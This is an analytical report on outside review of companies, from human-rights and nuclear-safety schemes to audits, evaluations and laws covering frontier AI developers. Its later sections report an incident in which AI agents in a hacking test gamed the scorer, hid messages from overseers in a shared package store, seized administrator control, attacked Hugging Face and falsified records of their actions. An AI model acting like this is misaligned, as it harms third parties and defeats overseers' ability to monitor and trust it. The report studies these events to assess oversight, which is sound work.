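GNI's board decides whether the company is honestly trying to apply the principles and is getting better at it. A company can meet this standard even if it has handled some government demands badly. In the 2015–2016 cycle, the board found all five companies compliant: Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo. When every company passes, none has much reason to worry about being the worst.

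If a company fails, the board can require corrective steps, place it under special review and eventually end its membership. Expulsion could embarrass a company that advertises its membership, but would not take away its right to do business.

The public learns much less than the board. GNI publishes a combined report that groups the cases and makes most of them anonymous. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* explains that this protects companies' ability to keep resisting excessive government demands. This is a serious reason, because a government that learned how a company had resisted its last order could draft the next one to rule out the same tactic. But outsiders cannot tell from an anonymous case which company behaved well.

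### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since 2008, withdrew in October 2013. Earlier that year Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. EFF said the government had blocked GNI's companies from sharing crucial information about the surveillance with other members. It no longer wanted to put its name to joint statements with companies that could not speak freely.

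EFF left because it doubted that audits of companies, "no matter how independent", could uncover weaknesses that a government had created in secret (resignation statement, quoted by EFF, 2013). A company might cooperate fully with its assessor and still have to leave out the most important fact. Stronger penalties would not have helped, because the company would have had to break the law to satisfy the reviewer.

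When EFF resigned, GNI also lost a critic with the technical knowledge to ask awkward questions. In February 2016, Labowitz and Posner (2016) announced in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* that their centre was leaving too. A voluntary scheme has to keep both companies and critics as members, and concessions to either group can drive the other away.

### The latest assessments

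GNI is now in its fifth cycle. It published the first results on 4 November 2026 in its annual report for 2025, which *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) summarises. A panel drawn from GNI's wider membership now reviews each assessment first, but the board still makes the final decision.

Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia and Zoom completed GNI assessments in 2025. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes how the longer-standing members have built GNI's principles into their management. Google has linked its executive council on human rights to a senior compliance council, and Meta has given its human rights staff a way to take problems up to the chief executive. The three newcomers received advice on basics. Zoom was advised to set up a dedicated human rights function under a senior manager, MTN to simplify its guidance for regional staff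 who are not experts, and Wikimedia to write down a standard way of handling government demands.

The companies did create these structures and procedures, and repeated assessments plausibly helped. But GNI chose and reported the examples, much as the Council of Europe chose the success stories in its booklets. The examples do not show that Google or Meta refused more improper demands than it would have without the assessments.

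European law is another possible cause. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to free expression. Google incorporated these assessments into risk procedures that GNI's principles had already influenced. GNI presents this as evidence that voluntary commitments prepare companies for regulation. That may be right, but a company that expects regulation also has good reason to join a voluntary scheme and take it seriously.

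GNI's assessment cycle is running late. In *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, Aung (2025) expected assessors to finish with every company by the end of 2025, but they finished with only six of the 15 companies GNI had listed. Assessments of Microsoft, Ericsson, Nokia and Cloudflare took place in 2026, and GNI will publish those results in 2027. Even when an assessor has good access, a review of one company can take a year or more to reach the public.

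### Secret grades for nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives companies clear grades but keeps the grades secret. American power companies set it up in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another accident at any one plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

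INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, and it spends about two weeks watching people work and reading records. Experienced operators can tell by watching whether a control room is well run, which a lawyer couldn't judge from reading its procedures. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO shares its grades with the industry's executives but not with the public. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had scored, by name. An executive whose company had a bad grade had to sit among the people whose businesses he was putting at risk. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can raise what a company pays for insurance.

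The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up both pressures with its power to fine a company or close its plant. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and the chairman and the president soon left.

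Confidential criticism from peers had failed at Peach Bottom for years. After the regulator acted, INPO's judgment seems to have carried more weight, and it covered the executives responsible for the sleeping operators as well as the operators themselves. The regulator and INPO probably achieved more together than either would have alone, but the order of events suggests that the regulator deserves most of the credit for ending the stalemate.

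American reactors' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to nearly 90% in 2000. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but a plant that rarely has to shut down unexpectedly is usually in better order. INPO's inspections may well have contributed, but their effect is hard to isolate because they covered every plant, leaving no ungraded group for comparison, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

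Money also mattered in other ways. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and the owners of almost half the reactors sold them to companies that competed in those markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) linked these sales and the related mergers to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. INPO inspected both the plants that were sold and those that were not, so its reviews are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

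### What separated the stronger reviews from the weaker ones

Publicity does not seem to determine whether a review changes companies' behavior. Section 54 statements are public and have apparently changed little, while INPO's grades are secret and probably changed a good deal. INPO's audience could understand a grade and had a strong reason to care about it. A shopper who finds a slavery statement on a retailer's website can rarely tell whether it is better than a competitor's, and has many other things to think about.

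Whether reviewers examine a company's conduct also seems to matter. INPO's teams watch people work and GNI's assessors follow particular cases, while nobody has to check a slavery statement against conditions in a company's factories. This may be why there is better evidence of changed procedures for GNI than for section 54, even though section 54 imposes a legal duty and GNI membership is voluntary. But companies that volunteer for assessment are probably already more willing to change.

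INPO, the strongest case, also had the strongest pressure behind it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found more security gaps where a regime had weak leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement. They also expected a purely voluntary certification scheme to win only modest compliance, because a company that stayed out would risk little beyond its reputation. INPO avoided that problem. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, and each had to consider its insurer and regulator.

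INPO combined expert inspection, comparable grades, a shared fear of accidents, insurance and a powerful regulator, so its success cannot show which of these a reviewer could do without. The measures of success also differ: published statements for section 54, management procedures for GNI, and plant performance for INPO. The three schemes suggest that a duty to publish is unlikely to achieve much on its own, but they are too few to show how well thorough inspection would work without a regulator behind it, which is the question GRETA's design raises for companies.

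Britain may soon provide a cleaner test of how penalties affect companies' statements. If Parliament passes the Immigration and Asylum Bill and ministers bring in the fines, companies will face a real penalty but still no inspection. Researchers could then compare statements from before and after the change. The bill would also require statements to cover set topics, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the fines from the effect of clearer rules.

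## Who reviews AI developers' safety frameworks now, and what can they see?

As of December 2026, several kinds of outsiders examine frontier developers, but the companies still decide most of what they see. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal right to inside information, but little duty to publish it. The private groups that publish the most have no right to inside information. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the month, but most of the terms are not yet settled.

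### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and company governance. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight American and Chinese companies, and none got higher than a C+.

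The institute can grade companies without their permission or cooperation. Its grades are also easy to compare, a feature that seems to have helped the TIP Report influence governments. But the panel relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, along with a questionnaire they are free to ignore. A well-written framework could earn credit even if the company's staff don't follow it.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the sort of evidence such a panel would miss. It cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models breached Hugging Face. According to the Times, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The reporters had seen company emails, and no one could have learned this from OpenAI's published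 framework.

### Testers whom the developers let in

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models can do long tasks on their own, and whether they might do so dangerously. Developers give it access by agreement, and the terms vary. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. Later that year, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, after reading an unredacted version.

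METR takes no payment from the companies for these evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still needs their goodwill for the next evaluation, much as a GRETA member who wants a second term needs a nomination from their home country. If METR finds a problem, the developer decides what to do about it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives the industry's view of such work in a report on how its members use outside assessors. The report describes three purposes: confirming a developer's own results, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The third purpose is useful to the developer but provides little independent scrutiny.

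Confirmation can take three forms. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, usually focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This can reveal mistakes in the original tests, or show that a small change in the wording of a question changes the result. Assessors may instead review the method, for instance by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. Or they may examine the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

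The Forum acknowledges that all three have limits. Rerunning tests takes time and computing power, and may be impossible if it would expose trade secrets. A review of methods misses errors that occur when staff run the tests. A review of the whole argument relies on documents, which describe how the company designed its safeguards and may not match how they work in practice. GRETA had the same problem with the closed centre on Samos.

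Assessors who choose their own methods can avoid some of these problems. They may try to get past a model's safeguards with techniques real attackers would use, or borrow methods from other fields such as safety engineering. A developer that has tested for the wrong danger is more likely to find out this way than by having someone repeat its tests.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to the developer, and calls for it only "where appropriate". That is reasonable for a research partnership but weak for a review, because the company most in need of scrutiny can decide that scrutiny is not appropriate yet. The Forum's report also excludes auditing and legal compliance. The assessments it describes would help an outsider judge whether a claim about a model is true, but would show much less about whether managers followed the company's safety framework.

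According to the Forum, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. GRETA, by contrast, can assess every country against the same treaty articles.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the arrangement that most resembles the first step of a GRETA evaluation. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited companies to answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, including how they identify risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and handle incidents.

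The OECD publishes the answers under each company's name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first twenty or so organisations to reply, along with many that build nothing near the frontier. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and companies face no penalty for not replying. GRETA would achieve little if it only collected and published answers in this way.

### What European officials can demand

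The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they meet this duty by following the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, but those that reject the code must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

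Under the safety chapter, a signatory gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each new model, it also submits a report explaining what risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. It must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Given the shortage the Forum describes, the second exception could be important.

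The AI Office can check these documents by demanding further information and by testing a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, selected by the Commission, can formally alert the Office to a model that appears to pose a serious risk. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

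On paper, the AI Office has better access than GRETA and can impose penalties, which GRETA cannot. Publication is the weak point, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this helps others assess or reduce the risks. No rule obliges the AI Office to publish its own findings on each company at regular intervals. The public has to trust that officials read the full documents carefully, somewhat as it has to trust INPO's secret grades for nuclear plants.

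### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made the previously voluntary safety framework a legal requirement. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations are subject to the full law and must publish a framework and follow it. If a company breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about following it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

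The law mainly requires a company to follow its own rules, most of which the company still writes itself. The company can also change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its *Preparedness Framework*, so violating the framework's clause about halting development might not violate the law.

California's emergency services office receives some information that the public does not. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could matter a good deal, since the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection from retaliation.

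SB 53 does not require outside review. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it can lawfully report that none did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and publish annual reports. If those reports name companies and assess each one, New York will have something closer to GRETA's published evaluations than California does.

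### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the two-page text, in which each company commits itself to four layers of control:

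1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
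4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then to review whether it is complying with the accord. (The December list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.)

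The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every date by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The auditors will also be in place up to a month before the standards for the controls are due.

The choice of standard is a bigger problem. Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that worked as designed. The four commitments also do not mention safety frameworks, so an auditor might never check whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

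Little is known about how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who qualifies, but she is right about the gap. The Global Network Initiative has far more detailed rules for its assessors.

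The accord also doesn't guarantee auditors access to models, records or staff, so their access depends on each contract. Trump seemed doubtful about how much an outsider could see. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as quoted by Duball.

Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish any of their findings. According to the text, the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology. It is hard to see how they will if a company can withhold a critical audit and announce a favourable one.

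The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he also said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name possible members. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

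Still, the accord commits six powerful companies to outside assessment and sets dates for arranging it, which neither California nor New York has done. The task force could easily ask for more at its next meeting. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), a Reuters report on the December meeting, says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could be broader than checking that controls run as designed. The first contracts will show how the companies interpret that phrase.

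### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Standard | Access to non-public information | What is public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The institute's own indicators | Only what companies volunteer | A grade for each company, with reasons | Bad publicity |
| METR and similar testers | The tester's methods, or the developer's own claims | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Often a report, sometimes subject to the developer's approval | The developer decides |
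| OECD reporting | The G7 code of conduct | None beyond the company's answers | The answers | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act, with the code as one way to comply | Full frameworks and model reports; officials can demand more and test models | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | Orders, restrictions, or fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the developer's own framework | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework and a report on each new model | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
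| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Mainly the developer's own framework | Incident reports and other disclosures to a new state office | The framework and the office's annual reports | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | For the company and its auditor to agree | No duty to publish | The board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

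### A proposal to check companies against their own frameworks

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what an outside review could involve. It argues that such reviews could lead a company's staff to follow its framework more carefully, and give its board, investors and regulators better grounds for trusting the company.

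Homewood and colleagues also consider the drawbacks of these reviews. A reviewer who sees how a company protects its models could leak that information or become a target for spies. Reviews take money and staff time, and a critical one could damage a company that was open with its reviewers while more secretive rivals escaped criticism. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them.

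They divide the design of a review into six questions:

- Who conducts the review?
- What evidence can the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer judge compliance?
- What does the public learn?
- How do the findings affect decisions to develop or release a model?
- When do the reviews take place?

For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company can therefore begin with a modest review and extend it later, or be ambitious about some questions and minimalist about others. If it gave its reviewer excellent evidence but disclosed almost nothing, it would learn a lot about itself, but outsiders would have to take its word for the result. A company that published everything from a review of a few policy documents would let outsiders see the full findings, but those findings would rest on little evidence.

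To settle whether OpenAI's work on its Astra model broke the company's rule about halting development, a reviewer would need dated internal records and probably interviews with staff. A finding that OpenAI should have paused would be far more useful before the model's release than a year later.

Choosing who should conduct the review is also difficult. Accountants know how to trace a decision through a company's records but may not recognise a badly designed test of a model's ability to hack. An AI research group has the opposite strengths. Desai makes a similar point about the accord. The obvious solution is a mixed team. GRETA, whose panel has been made up largely of lawyers, has faced a version of this problem.

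The annual outside review in Anthropic's policy already resembles a modest version of the proposal.

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding review. Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and would also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second task covers adequacy, which a compliance review mostly leaves out, so a company that kept every promise in a weak framework could still do badly.

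The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as the products it sells. Auditors would look at the models staff use internally, how the organisation protects secrets and how managers make decisions about safety. They would need what the proposal calls "deep, secure access to non-public information".

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, and the reader has to take a fair amount on trust. At the fourth, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The techniques for the higher levels still need work.

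These levels indicate how reliable an audit is, but they are easy to mistake for safety grades. A company could receive a damning audit at the second level and a glowing one at the first, and the damning one would be more reliable. Publishing only the level would leave out the audit's findings, which are more important.

The proposal's conditions for success also describe what is missing now. The field needs high standards, so that audits do not become box-ticking or fall behind the technology. It also needs many more qualified auditors, quickly and without a drop in quality, and stronger reasons for companies to take part. The accord may strengthen those reasons, but it does not require even the first assurance level, and six large companies all looking for an auditor in the same month could make the shortage worse.

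### Which parts of a GRETA round already exist?

Most of the early steps of a GRETA evaluation have some counterpart in AI. The OECD has a common questionnaire. The AI Office can legally require further answers, and its scientific panel is a standing group of independent experts whose alerts could serve some of the same purpose as GRETA's urgent procedure. Developers already comment on draft reports about their models, as OpenAI did with METR's, though OpenAI had a right of approval that no government has over GRETA's reports. California's legal protection for whistleblowers gives insiders some of the safety that confidentiality gives NGOs, and the AI Office has its own channel for confidential tips.

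GRETA's country visits have only a partial counterpart in the review of AI developers. METR and the AI Office can examine a model, sometimes in depth, but neither has a standing right to spend a week inside each company, choose whom to meet and ask junior staff whether they follow the written procedure. An auditor under the accord could do this if its contract allowed it, whereas GRETA does not need a contract with the government it reviews.

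None of these arrangements produces a full public report on each developer that draws on internal evidence, covers the same theme for every developer and includes the company's reply. The AI Safety Index compares named companies but has no access to their internal evidence. The AI Office can get that evidence but has no duty to publish a comparison.

No one checks whether a company has acted on a published list of earlier recommendations, the way GRETA and the Committee of the Parties do with governments. An AI developer that receives critical advice from METR or a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute can wait for public attention to move on. Under the accord, a board committee should follow up on the auditor's findings, but it sits inside the company and doesn't report to anyone outside.

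## Have outside reviews changed what AI developers do?

Outside reviewers have persuaded AI developers to make modest changes, such as answering a questionnaire, rerunning a test or handing over more data. Larger changes have mostly followed an accident, a lawsuit, a government order or a company's own tests. It would be hard to separate the effect of the reviews from other influences, as Kelley and Simmons did for trafficking laws, because there are so few frontier developers.

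### Two editions of a scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* offers a simple test, because the institute grades mostly the same companies on mostly the same indicators about twice a year. The first column of scores below comes from the December edition (2025) and the second from the July edition (2026). A C is worth 2.0 points and a D 1.0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
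|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

Seven of the eight companies scored lower in July, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. If the Index led companies to improve, the effect was too small to show in these totals. But small changes in score mean little. OpenAI dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, which probably lowered scores. Two members of the expert panel had left and one had joined.

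The grade for safety frameworks is a fairer comparison, since it covers the same four indicators in both editions. Anthropic rose from C+ to B-, Meta from D+ to C- and Alibaba Cloud from F to D-. Google DeepMind and xAI fell, and the other three kept the same grade. Even this grade is noisy, since Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework in July and the institute attributed the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

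The next table follows the December recommendations that were specific enough to check.

| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace loosely defined danger thresholds with numbers | Same advice again |
| Anthropic | Use credibly independent evaluators | Credited with commitments to third-party audits |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | Same advice again |
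| OpenAI | Bring public positions into line with safety commitments | Same advice again |
| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable and clarify who acts on them | Same advice again, though its framework covers more risks |
| Meta | Complete the institute's survey | Done |
| Meta | Set up transparent protections for whistleblowers | Reasonable policy, undermined by enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement |
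| xAI | Assess more risks and define how to act on warning signs | Same advice again |
| Z.ai | Publish a full framework and a whistleblower policy | Neither done |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Publish a framework and a whistleblower policy, and complete the survey | None done |

Filling in a survey takes a company a few days of staff time, but a numerical threshold could one day force it to delay a product. In July the panel was still asking all three leading companies for a threshold. European states responded similarly to GRETA's advice, passing laws more readily than they paid compensation.

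Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. It failed in the first edition, in 2024, and has improved since. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so Meta may have been preparing for regulators. xAI answered the survey for the December edition, got a D, and did not answer the next survey. The bad grade may have made xAI less willing to cooperate, though it may have had other reasons.

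The clearest sign of the Index's influence is in whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its policy. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described theirs in reply to the institute's questions, and Anthropic had promised to publish a version soon. California had meanwhile passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, which gave both companies another reason to look at their policies.

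No developer appears to have said that it changed anything because of the Index. After the December edition, Google DeepMind told Euronews (2025) that it continued to "innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", but it could have said the same after any grade.

### Promises made to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

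A company that scored zero had disclosed nothing publicly, but it may still have protected its models. Companies have decent reasons to keep quiet about security. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that they disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. California's SB 53 has since made some disclosure mandatory, while the White House Accord lets companies keep their audits private.

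At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, which included publishing safety frameworks by February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found that 12 companies had published one. It scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a good deal without inventing anything.

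Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute was still telling both to publish a full one. Neither seems to have faced any consequence beyond a bad grade.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They did so while several organisations were publicly scoring them, which is fairly strong evidence that scoring alone does not make a company keep a promise that is difficult to keep.

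### Twenty-two recommendations and their fate

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed public answer to outside reviewers in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. It asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method.

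The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model card, the technical document published with the model, that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It described the main changes and explained why it had refused the other three urgent recommendations.

| What the reviewers wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A clearer account of the attacker's assumed resources | Clarified it |
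| More training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, and a test the model could not have seen before | Added both |
| The latest version of a virology test | Updated it |
| Better reporting of refusals and of how human experts perform | Added it |
| Several attempts per question, with the best one counted, in every evaluation | Tried this in some evaluations and expected little gain from the rest |
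| Removal of a laboratory troubleshooting test with incomplete coverage | Kept it, because removal would leave a gap |
| Refusals counted as zero in comparisons with closed models | Declined, because it expected the same conclusion |

Accepting half of the recommendations is respectable, and an itemised reply is much more useful than a statement that a company "engaged with experts". But the recommendations OpenAI accepted improved its evidence without changing its plan to release the model. OpenAI also chose the reviewers and did its own count of the recommendations it had followed, whereas GRETA itself judges whether a state has acted on its advice.

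### METR's six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR carried out a review that was closer to a GRETA country visit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

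The reviewers could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. As usual, METR worked without pay, but it had about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

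The agents had been taking a test in which they had to exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the records METR examined.

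The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The clearest effect of METR's review was on the evidence it received. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 records chosen by a broader search. METR thinks the final collection covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the relevant week.

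METR depends on companies to invite it, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting outside reviewers. It says this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. GRETA's members have less reason to worry about this, because a state that dislikes its report is still due for the next evaluation.

### What OpenAI changed after the breach

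OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR, and accepted in it that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board, but saw no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

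OpenAI then set out a long list of changes. It was cutting research systems off from most of the internet, confining risky code more tightly, and extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and testing. A serious alert now goes to staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI will also set rules for who decides to stop a test. It believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

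Several of these changes were still under way in August, and METR did not check any of them. The terms of its review excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI says that METR's work informed its analysis, but the security measures cannot have been responses to METR's recommendations, because METR was not asked to make any. The most obvious cause is the breach itself, since OpenAI would have had to fix the problem after its agents attacked another firm, even without a report.

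### Did the report or the legal threat do more?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly three months after the company announced its changes. The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused the changes, but fear of a lawsuit might have. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to Park, a writer for the news site Forkast. Bonta had said his office was involved from the start, and by early September he had opened an investigation, according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR's team had arrived on 29 July, before the fifteen states made their demand.

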